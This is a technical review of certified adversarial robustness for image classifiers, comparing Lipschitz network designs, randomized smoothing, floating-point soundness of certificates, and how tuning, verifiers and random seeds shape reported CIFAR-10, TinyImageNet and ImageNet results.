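BRONet's formula is a reflection. It reverses the part of the input that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so the input keeps its length. It needs no step-by-step approximation, unlike SOC and LOT, a 2022 design that computes (VVᵀ)^(−1/2)V. Lai and colleagues cite evidence that SOC's truncated series can produce layers that are not 1-Lipschitz. When they started LOT from ordinary random weights, its matrices were still not orthogonal after 50 iterations. Either error would make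 the certificate overstate the network's robustness.

The layer designs perform almost equally well when the architecture and training are the same. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the LiResNet architecture and trained them with the same loss and generated images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy ranged from 85.4% to 87.2%, and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 76.4% to 78.3%. The Cayley layers came within 0.6 points of BRONet's on both measures, whereas the original Cayley network trails BRONet by 7.0 points in clean accuracy and 9.2 in certified accuracy. Most of the progress between 2021 and 2025 must therefore have come from better architectures and losses. The newer layers helped mainly by using less memory and time, which made larger networks practical.

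### CIFAR-10 scores without extra data

The last column gives the clean accuracy lost, in percentage points, relative to the 96.00% that VanillaBench lists for an undefended WideResNet-28-10. All the scores are from Hu and colleagues' comparison.

| Year | Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% | 21.4 |
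| 2021 | SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% | 19.7 |
| 2022 | LOT | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% | 18.9 |
| 2022 | AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% | 24.4 |
| 2023 | SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 22.7 |
| 2024 | LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 15.0 |
| 2025 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% | 14.4 |
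| 2026 | LipNeXt, smaller | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% | 14.5 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | 11.0 |

From Cayley to the larger LipNeXt, clean accuracy rose by 10.4 points and certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose by 11.8 points.

LipNeXt's gain in clean accuracy comes from its size. At 64 million parameters, its clean accuracy is no higher than BRONet's, although its certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher at 36/255 and 3.4 points higher at 108/255. It exceeds BRONet's clean accuracy by 3.4 points only when the network is four times as large. However, an earlier large network, SLL, has lower clean accuracy with 236 million parameters than the Cayley network has with 21 million.

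### Clean accuracy against large radii

AOL leads at 108/255 but has the lowest clean accuracy in the table, 13.4 points below the larger LipNeXt's.

Much of this trade-off comes from the loss. For two classes, the version introduced with AOL is

L = t × log(1 + exp(−(M − m)/t)),

where M is the correct class's margin, m is an offset that demands extra margin, and t is called the temperature. The temperature controls how training divides its effort between images. Take a misclassified image with M = −0.1 and a correctly classified one with M = 0.4, which already has a certificate at 72/255, and set m to zero. With t = 0.25, the loss pulls 3.6 times as hard on the misclassified image. With t = 1, it pulls only 1.3 times as hard, so training spends more of the network's limited capacity on widening margins that are already positive. Certified accuracy rises at large radii, and fewer images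 end up on the right side of the boundary.

Lai and colleagues tried to distribute that capacity more evenly. Their logit annealing loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class after the offset. The factor is 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001 at p = 0.9, so images with large margins have almost no effect on training. Compared with plain cross-entropy on a small CIFAR-10 network, this loss raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 76.9%. On TinyImageNet it raised both, by 1.3 and 1.4 points.

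The two LipNeXt networks show the same tension. The larger one has higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy at 36/255, but lower certified accuracy at 72/255 and 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower results to overfitting, because CIFAR-10 has too few images for a network of that size.

### Robust images without a certificate

A Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which a network's scores change anywhere, but near most images they change more slowly. The certificates are therefore conservative, especially at larger radii. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a BRONet with 81.1% clean accuracy.

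| ℓ2 radius | Certified | AutoAttack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

At 108/255, more than a fifth of the test images are undecided, and a tighter proof could probably certify many of them. Better verification could therefore raise certified accuracy more for these networks than for those trained on interval bounds, which leave few images undecided.

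Lai and colleagues also attacked their larger BRONet with ℓ∞ perturbations, which it had not been trained to resist. Its accuracy was 81.6% on clean images and 68.8% under attack at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. CC-Dist, the ReLU network trained for that radius, has almost the same clean accuracy and is only about two points more accurate under attack. But verification software certifies 64.60% of images for CC-Dist, while BRONet's ℓ2 certificates could cover at most 42.5% at that ℓ∞ radius.

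### How LipNeXt trains orthogonal matrices

Most earlier designs store unconstrained weights, compute an orthogonal matrix from them at every training step and pass the gradients back through that calculation. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix itself and changes it only by rotation:

new W = W × exp(Δ), where exp(Δ) = I + Δ + Δ²/2 + Δ³/6 + …

The matrix Δ comes from the gradient and the learning rate, after a projection that makes it skew-symmetric (Δᵀ = −Δ). The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is always orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices.

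When there are two values, a step of size 0.01 rotates them by 0.01 radians. Ordinary gradient descent would multiply by I + Δ instead, which also stretches every input by a factor of 1.00005. After 100,000 such steps, inputs would be stretched about 148-fold.

Computing the full exponential for every matrix at every step would take too long. But large networks need small learning rates, so Δ is usually small and a few terms of the series are enough. Hu and colleagues stop at Δ² for the smallest steps and use more terms for larger ones. In the example, stopping at Δ² reduces the accumulated stretch after 100,000 steps to about 0.01%. After each pass through the training data, they also replace every matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

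A second safeguard averages the weights. Every few steps, training returns to an earlier matrix and applies half of the rotation accumulated since then. Leaving out this averaging lowered the larger network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 84.4%. Leaving out the replacement step lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points but certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.9 points.

Brau and colleagues note that this kind of training works on matrices but that no comparable update is known for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore needs another way to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Transformers, the usual choice for very large networks, use attention for this, but attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

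### Shifts instead of convolutions

Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. A channel is one of the values that a network stores for each position in the image. A kernel that averages each pixel with its neighbour turns a row of alternating 1s and −1s into zeros, while a kernel with a single 1 moves the row sideways. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of learned convolutions, since a convolution that can only shift has nothing to learn.

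Each LipNeXt block multiplies the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix R. It then moves a quarter of the channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions, leaves the rest in place, and multiplies by Rᵀ. Finally, it multiplies by another orthogonal matrix M and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Training adjusts R and M, so the network learns which combinations of channels to move. Information travels one pixel per block and can cross much of a small image in 32 blocks.

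On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 62.2% with no shifts, 85.0% with a quarter of the channels shifted and 79.0% with all of them shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel loses the information about where each feature was. They also add a learned number to each position, because the shifts wrap around the edges and the network would otherwise have no information about location. Without these numbers, clean accuracy was 84.3%.

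### Generated data and a larger network

Generated images help these networks far more than they helped SortNet.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
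| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Lai and colleagues added 4 million generated images to CIFAR-10's training data, which raised BRONet's clean accuracy by 5.6 points and its certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 by 12.0 points. With generated data, both BRONet and LipNeXt exceed AOL's certified accuracy of 49.0% at that radius, and their clean accuracy is at least 15 points higher than AOL's. A shortage of data therefore explains part of the apparent trade-off between clean accuracy and certified accuracy at large radii.

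The largest LipNeXt has 92.7% clean accuracy, 3.3 points below the undefended WideResNet-28-10 and 6.8 below the best undefended accuracy on record. This is higher than the 91.79% average of the adversarially trained models on RobustBench's ℓ2 track. Those models, however, are tested at radius 0.5, where the top-ranked one has 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42).

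The 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 needs confirmation. Doubling the network from 256 to 512 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2.5. On CIFAR-100, the same doubling raised clean accuracy by only 1.5 points but certified accuracy by 4.0. In the experiments without generated data, gaining 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 took four times as many parameters. Hu and colleagues give a single score for each network, so the variation between training runs is unknown, and there appears to be no independent replication yet. The 88.2% of the 256-million-parameter network is easier to accept, because it is only one point above BRONet's score with generated data.

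### TinyImageNet and full-size ImageNet

On TinyImageNet, where overfitting might also have been expected, the larger LipNeXt is better at every radius. None of these networks used generated data.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL | 1.1 billion | 32.1% | 23.2% | 16.8% | 12.0% |
| LiResNet | 133 million | 40.9% | 26.2% | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
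| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 million | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

LipNeXt's 45.5% is 2.5 points below the undefended CNN-7, but this gap understates the accuracy LipNeXt gives up, because CNN-7 is a far smaller network. The adversarially trained PreActResNet18, also much smaller than LipNeXt, reaches 50.90%.

On full-size ImageNet, researchers usually evaluate Lipschitz networks at a radius of 36/255 and randomized smoothing at a radius of 1. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, because a network trained for the larger one loses a great deal of clean accuracy.

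| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Trained for | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
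| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1, clean accuracy more than doubled from LiResNet to LipNeXt. At radius 36/255, Hu and colleagues report a 3% advance in certified accuracy, which roughly matches LipNeXt's lead over BRONet trained without generated images. But with 2 million generated images, BRONet comes within half a point of the largest LipNeXt in certified accuracy, using less than a twentieth of the parameters. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is still 4.7 points higher.

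All these networks are much less accurate on clean images than undefended ones, even at a radius as small as 36/255. The undefended record on ImageNet is 91.00%, so the loss of clean accuracy is 34.0 points at radius 36/255 and 50.0 points at radius 1. Even the median undefended model on the same leaderboard, at about 82.6%, is more than 25 points ahead of them.

Still larger networks might help close the gap. Hu and colleagues varied width and depth on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1. With the depth fixed at 32 blocks, they widened the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, which multiplies the parameters by 16. Clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling of the parameters added 2 to 3 points of clean accuracy, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking.

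The gains from adding depth shrank sooner. At a width of 2,048, going from 16 to 32 blocks added 2.3 points of clean accuracy, while going from 64 to 128 added 0.5 points and slightly lowered certified accuracy. With the total fixed at one billion parameters, 32 blocks worked best.

Gains on all 1,000 classes were smaller. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.1 points of clean accuracy at 36/255 and 0.8 at radius 1. At 1.1 points per doubling, the network would need about 31 more doublings to match the record for undefended networks, so increasing size alone is not a realistic way to close the gap. An obvious next step is to train on generated images, which added 3.0 points to BRONet's clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues propose training on large collections of captioned images.

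Training time is less of an obstacle than one would expect from the parameter counts. On eight H100 graphics cards, a pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for the 86-million-parameter BRONet. BRONet's frequency calculations need high-precision complex numbers, whereas LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that modern hardware processes quickly.

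### Whether the certificates survive rounding

Like the proofs from verification programs, these certificates assume exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding matters, using small, fully connected ReLU networks run in 32-bit arithmetic. The certifier, which Murray had co-developed earlier, calculates with exact fractions and has a computer-checked proof of correctness, so any false certificate had to come from rounding inside the network.

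Murray found false certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, including 0.141 for CIFAR-10, attacks on every certified test image found no counterexample.

The result changes if someone tampers with the weights. Murray added a constant of several million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. The two changes cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the rounding errors on such large numbers swamp the real signal. The CIFAR-10 network lost less than two points of clean accuracy, yet 370 of its certified images (7.9%) had a counterexample at the standard radius. A Lipschitz certificate on a network from an untrusted supplier is therefore less reliable than it seems.

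Murray's remedy subtracts a proven limit on the rounding error from the margin before certifying. On MNIST this lowers certified accuracy only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 certified accuracy falls from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% if the certifier also measures the network's behaviour in 64-bit arithmetic. The correction does not lower certified accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies no images.

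This matters for LipNeXt because bfloat16 keeps even fewer significant digits than the 16-bit format Murray tested. Brau and colleagues observe that whether LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic used throughout training. Small errors also multiply across blocks. If rounding left each of 32 blocks with a constant of 1.005 instead of 1, the network's constant could be as high as 1.17, and at that value a claimed radius of 36/255 would really be about 31/255. Measuring the finished matrices at high precision and certifying in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic would remove most of the doubt, but nobody seems to have published such a check.

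Programming and approximation errors can do more damage than rounding errors. Brau and colleagues report that the exact certifier's developers found flaws in the software for GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. One network appeared certified on 98.42% of MNIST images at radius 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. Brau and colleagues also warn that the power method, which LiResNet uses to estimate its Lipschitz constants, approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early makes every certified radius too large.

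### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also depends on a Lipschitz bound, as Brau and colleagues explain, but the bound comes from the added noise and holds for any network. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network predicts the top class with probability p under that noise, the certified radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the radius is 0.82. Hu and colleagues note that estimating p takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image, so most studies test at most 1,000 images, and the guarantee remains statistical. A single noise level cannot suit both small and large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to set the noise level for each image, which adds about 60% to the computation. Compared with earlier methods that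 adapt the noise, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 15.7% at radius 1, and the paper reports a 17.1% gain on ImageNet at radius 1. Many recent methods remove the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues train the classifier on noise that the diffusion model handles badly, and report the highest certified accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Rounding errors can also invalidate smoothing certificates, as *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) shows.

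## How tuning and verification change the reported numbers

Papers on ℓ∞ certified training usually compare a new method with scores copied from older papers, because retraining and verifying the older networks takes too much computation. The older networks may have had less tuning or a weaker verifier, so the new method may score higher without having a better loss function. Two research groups have retrained the main methods under equal conditions to separate these effects.

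### One library for six methods

Mao and colleagues put six certified training methods into one library, CTBench. On each benchmark, they trained the same CNN-7 on the same schedule with all six methods. They checked every network with the same verifier, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. For each method, they searched a grid of settings, including the weight penalty and the share of the clean loss.

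They also corrected two errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalization. Some programs split a large batch into parts and normalized each part separately, and some used different averages for different terms of the loss within a single training step.

Tuning mattered more than the corrections in the one case where CTBench reports their effects separately. The published certified accuracy of IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3 was 93.10%. In CTBench, the same settings gave 93.18% and new settings gave 93.80%. Mao and colleagues caution that the two effects cannot be fully separated, because the corrected code allows settings that the old code did not.

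Kaulen and colleagues ran a similar check with their own library on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They retrained IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with published settings, and each method's clean accuracy came within about half a percentage point of its published score. New code alone therefore explains little of the improvement that either group found.

### What a single network hides

Mao and colleagues tuned for the highest certified accuracy rather than for clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this lowered MTL-IBP's clean accuracy from 80.11% to 78.82% and raised its certified accuracy from 63.24% to 64.41%. STAPS lost 2.7 points of clean accuracy and gained 1.2 points of certified accuracy.

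The scores for CROWN-IBP are even harder to interpret. An older network had 71.52% clean and 53.97% certified accuracy, while the CTBench network has 67.60% and 57.11%. Neither network is better on both measures, so these scores don't show how good the method can be. Kaulen and colleagues later found a CROWN-IBP network with the same certified accuracy as CTBench's and 77.69% clean accuracy, ten points higher.

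They found it by searching for each method's whole Pareto front instead of a single best network. The table shows three networks from each front on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first in each cell.

| Radius and method | Highest clean accuracy | Middle of the front | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, IBP | 75.26%, 54.29% | 71.40%, 55.54% | 69.18%, 55.99% |
| 2/255, CROWN-IBP | 79.49%, 54.13% | 77.69%, 57.11% | 76.33%, 60.94% |
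| 2/255, SABR | 83.10%, 60.03% | 81.96%, 64.11% | 79.90%, 64.49% |
| 2/255, MTL-IBP | 81.54%, 62.82% | 79.87%, 64.54% | 79.10%, 64.61% |
| 8/255, IBP | 62.20%, 28.33% | 56.87%, 32.83% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
| 8/255, CROWN-IBP | 61.43%, 28.72% | 55.11%, 33.77% | 49.73%, 34.78% |
| 8/255, SABR | 59.12%, 28.68% | 58.12%, 31.55% | 54.93%, 34.96% |
| 8/255, MTL-IBP | 58.82%, 32.55% | 55.03%, 34.72% | 51.87%, 35.74% |

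The trade-off between clean and certified accuracy varies along the Pareto front. For SABR at 2/255, moving from the first network to the second lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points and raises certified accuracy by 4.1. Moving to the third lowers clean accuracy by another 2.1 points and raises certified accuracy by only 0.4. A researcher who reports only the network with the highest certified accuracy may therefore give up a lot of clean accuracy for a very small gain in certified accuracy. Reporting only the network with the highest clean accuracy can likewise give up a lot of certified accuracy for little gain. On TinyImageNet, one SABR network has 42.27% clean and 23.13% certified accuracy, and another has 42.10% and 27.42%.

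### How the search worked

Kaulen and colleagues gave each method 300 trials per benchmark, in three runs of 100, and trained a complete network in every trial. They used a statistical model fitted to the earlier trials to predict which settings would most enlarge the area under the front, and tried those next. They excluded extreme trade-offs; at 2/255, for example, a network needed at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy.

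Fully verifying every trial would have been impossible, so the search ranked networks by how many images fast bounds could certify. The branch-and-bound verifier αβ-CROWN then checked only the networks on the resulting Pareto front, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, released 145 networks from the final fronts, so other groups can check the certificates.

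At 8/255, the fast bounds rank the networks on each front in nearly the same order as the full verifier. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation is only 0.33 (1 would mean the same order), so the search may have missed networks that branch-and-bound would have certified more often. The limits on the settings may also have kept the search from finding better networks. On TinyImageNet, the best MTL-IBP networks use a bound weight α of about 0.001, the lowest value allowed.

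On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP improved the most. Kaulen and colleagues report a tuned network with 76.78% clean and 59.86% certified accuracy. Tuning does not explain the whole rise from the older score, because the older network had a different architecture and a longer training schedule. A better comparison is the CNN-7 network they trained in their own library, using CROWN-IBP with published settings. That network had 67.26% clean accuracy and 57.82% accuracy under attack, which is the most any verifier could certify. The tuned network's clean accuracy is 9.5 points higher, and its certified accuracy is above that limit.

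Much of the gain probably came from giving the clean loss more weight. CTBench's grid allowed the clean loss at most 30% of the weight, and the IBP and CROWN-IBP networks chosen for 2/255 were trained with no weight on it. Training for the CROWN-IBP network with 60.94% certified accuracy started with 85% of the weight on the clean loss and ended with more than 60%. Unlike CTBench, Kaulen and colleagues also left out loss fusion on CIFAR-10, because CROWN-IBP generally did better without it.

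On TinyImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP network was trained with a very small α and at 1.3 times the test radius. CTBench's grid for that dataset included neither setting. A grid that varies a few settings over familiar values can easily miss such combinations.

### How much of the newer methods' lead remains

The next table compares MTL-IBP, from 2024, with the 2021 version of IBP. Each cell gives MTL-IBP's lead in clean accuracy, then its lead in certified accuracy, in percentage points. The last column uses the networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected for comparison with the original papers.

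| Benchmark | Published scores | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.13, 0.52 | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.11, −0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 13.27, 10.39 | 11.33, 8.42 | 8.55, 8.45 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.41, 0.47 | 5.77, 0.13 | 2.70, −0.60 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 11.64, 8.22 | 9.20, 7.91 | 5.56, 9.66 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, better tuning removed about a third of the published lead in clean accuracy for methods that mix attacks with bounds, and about a fifth of their lead in certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, their clean lead halved but their certified lead grew. Mixing attacks with bounds therefore does improve accuracy at small radii, but it helps clean accuracy less than the original papers suggest.

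At the larger radii, little of the newer methods' advantage over IBP remains after retuning. Mao and colleagues calculate that on MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP's certified error was 8.15% larger than that of the best newer method before retuning and 2.48% larger afterward.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods in Kaulen and colleagues' search contribute networks to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP offer better trade-offs where clean accuracy is high, and SABR and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy is high. One IBP network reaches 62.20% clean accuracy, more than any newer method on the front, with 28.33% certified accuracy. But the ℓ∞-distance network trained on generated images has almost the same clean accuracy and nine points more certified accuracy, so even after tuning, these ReLU networks perform worse than the best specialized architecture.

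Distillation compares better with the tuned fronts on TinyImageNet, where De Palma's CC-Dist network has 43.78% clean and 27.88% certified accuracy and the nearest tuned SABR network has 42.10% and 27.42%. A robust teacher evidently adds some clean accuracy that 300 tuning trials did not produce.

### Settings chosen on the test images

Both groups, like De Palma, chose their settings based on results on the same images they used for the final scores, a practice that Kaulen and colleagues call "clearly problematic". Picking the best of hundreds of trials favours settings that happen to suit those images, so the final score is higher than the network would achieve on new ones.

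To test the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10, choosing settings on a held-out random 20% of the training images and then evaluating the resulting networks on the test set. At 2/255, for all four methods, every network on the new front did worse on both measures than some network from the original search. At 8/255 the same was true nearly everywhere. They conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated performance, but they show the fronts only as plots and give no figure for the drop.

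A rough calculation indicates how much chance could contribute. A certified accuracy of 64% on 10,000 images has a standard error of

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0048,

or about half a point. Differences between networks vary less than this, because certified networks tend to fail on the same images. Of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, all six CTBench networks for 2/255 certify 4,311 and none certifies 2,350. If their failures were independent, these numbers would be about 507 and 35. Lucky test images should therefore account for some tenths of a point, and a larger drop would need another cause. One candidate is the amount of training data, if the networks in the repeated search learned from only the remaining 40,000 images.

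Test-set tuning also affects the measured loss in clean accuracy. If researchers tuned the certified networks more than the undefended CNN-7 baseline, selection raised the certified networks' scores more, and the true loss is slightly larger than the published scores imply.

### What the verifier adds

The choice of verifier can reverse the ranking of methods. For the CTBench networks, the table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each of three kinds of verification certifies at 2/255.

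| Training method | Clean | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | Branch-and-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

MTL-IBP ranks first of the six when verified with branch-and-bound but last with either kind of fast bound. Progress in clean accuracy at this radius has therefore depended as much on better verifiers as on better training. A user who can't run minutes of computation per image would still have to choose a network with about 67% clean accuracy or one of the retuned CROWN-IBP networks.

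The choice among modern branch-and-bound programs matters much less. Mao and colleagues compared their verifier, MN-BaB, with OVAL, which De Palma uses. At 2/255, both certified 6,436 of the 10,000 images and disagreed on 15. At 8/255, they disagreed on nine.

Time limits also have a modest effect. When Kaulen and colleagues cut theirs from 1,000 seconds per image to 100 on CIFAR-10, most of the same networks stayed on the fronts, with somewhat lower certified accuracies. Verification time at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208 for the MTL-IBP networks and from 1,585 to 227 for the SABR networks. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures give six- to sevenfold. TinyImageNet needed 250 seconds per image for a similar result. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than raise time limits to certify a few more images.

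### Variation between training runs

Two runs with identical settings give different networks because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers reported the best result from three random seeds. For normally distributed results, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so if the standard deviation were 0.5 points, reporting the best run would inflate a score by about 0.4 points.

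CTBench instead takes its main results from one fixed seed, but a single seed can also overstate accuracy by chance. At 2/255, IBP's certified accuracy is 55.99% in the main results and averages 55.32% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.68. MTL-IBP leads STAPS by 0.20 points in the main results and by 0.04 on average.

Kaulen and colleagues based their half-point threshold for a tie on the largest standard deviation they measured over three seeds. Other experiments have shown more variation. When Melis and colleagues trained MTL-IBP three times on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy varied by ±0.90 points around its average of 35.05%. That is about as large as the published gain for ReLU networks at this radius since 2021. AD-CERT varied less in the same test, at 35.78% ± 0.15.

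The search also trains each setting only once, so random variation can put a mediocre setting on the front or keep a good one off it. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected settings with three seeds, some were worse on both measures than others from the same front.

### Two results for CC-Dist

The largest gap between reported results for the same method is for CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. De Palma's network has 81.55% clean and 64.60% certified accuracy, while Melis and colleagues got 81.04% and 59.80% when they implemented the method in CTBench. AD-CERT leads CC-Dist in certified accuracy by half a point in their main comparison, which uses De Palma's higher score, and by 5.4 points in their comparison under equal conditions.

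Variation between runs cannot explain a 4.8-point gap, because De Palma's six runs averaged 64.43% ± 0.24. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the settings and the teacher further could narrow it. They used AD-CERT's settings for both methods, although the two most important settings, α and the weight penalty, match De Palma's. They consider the teacher the main remaining difference. They used a ready-made network, whereas De Palma had chosen the teacher based on its student's results.

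The teacher is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Melis and colleagues tried four teachers at 8/255, CC-Dist's certified accuracy ranged only from 33.75% to 34.81%. De Palma's experiment at 2/255 is stronger evidence. A student trained with an undefended teacher had 62.52% certified accuracy, 2.7 points more than the rerun with a robust teacher.

The training code could also contribute to the gap, since De Palma computes the batch normalization averages from attacked images and CTBench computes them from unmodified ones. The verifiers also differ. Melis and colleagues stop the branch-and-bound stage after 400 seconds, while De Palma sets an overall limit of 600, which could matter because CC-Dist networks are slow to verify. But time limits had little effect in Kaulen and colleagues' experiments, so the 200-second difference probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

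Rerunning CC-IBP, the same method without a teacher, would help to locate the cause. Melis and colleagues report a rerun only at 8/255, where they get 34.80% certified accuracy, close to De Palma's average of 34.89%. If CC-IBP also fell several points short at 2/255, the problem would lie in the code or the verifier rather than in distillation.

The two groups' figures for CC-Dist's clean accuracy agree to within about half a point, so there is little doubt about how much clean accuracy it gives up. They disagree about its certified accuracy. By De Palma's figures, using the teacher improves both clean and certified accuracy over CC-IBP. A certified accuracy of 59.80% would be 3.7 points below De Palma's average for CC-IBP, which would mean that CC-Dist trades certified accuracy for clean accuracy.

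## How much of the gap has closed, and where it stopped closing

Clean accuracies vary little between research groups, so it is reasonable to measure the gap by subtracting one from another. Few papers do this, but Melis and colleagues list how far each certified network's clean accuracy falls below its own teacher's. Their figures cover only one year and one method, so they can't show how the gap has changed.

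### ReLU networks against an adversarially trained CNN-7

The best baseline for ℓ∞ is a CNN-7 trained adversarially at the same radius, because it has the same architecture and lacks only the proof. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the calculation compares the 2021 IBP network with De Palma's CC-Dist:

first gap = 88.23 − 66.84 = 21.39 points

present gap = 88.23 − 81.55 = 6.68 points

share closed = (21.39 − 6.68) / 21.39 = 69%

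The next table repeats this for the other settings. Each cell with two percentages gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. The baselines' certified figures come from small samples of test images (ten on MNIST, 500 elsewhere).

| Setting | Baseline | Early network | Recent network | First gap | Present gap | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43%, 0% | IBP: 97.67%, 93.10% | AD-CERT: 98.85%, 93.98% | 1.76 | 0.58 | 67% |
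| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.23%, 1.2% | IBP: 66.84%, 52.85% | CC-Dist: 81.55%, 64.60% | 21.39 | 6.68 | 69% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.16%, 0.0% | IBP: 48.94%, 34.97% | CC-Dist: 55.13%, 35.52% | 29.22 | 23.03 | 21% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.18%, 17.4% | IBP: 25.92%, 17.87% | CC-Dist: 43.78%, 27.88% | 21.26 | 3.40 | 84% |
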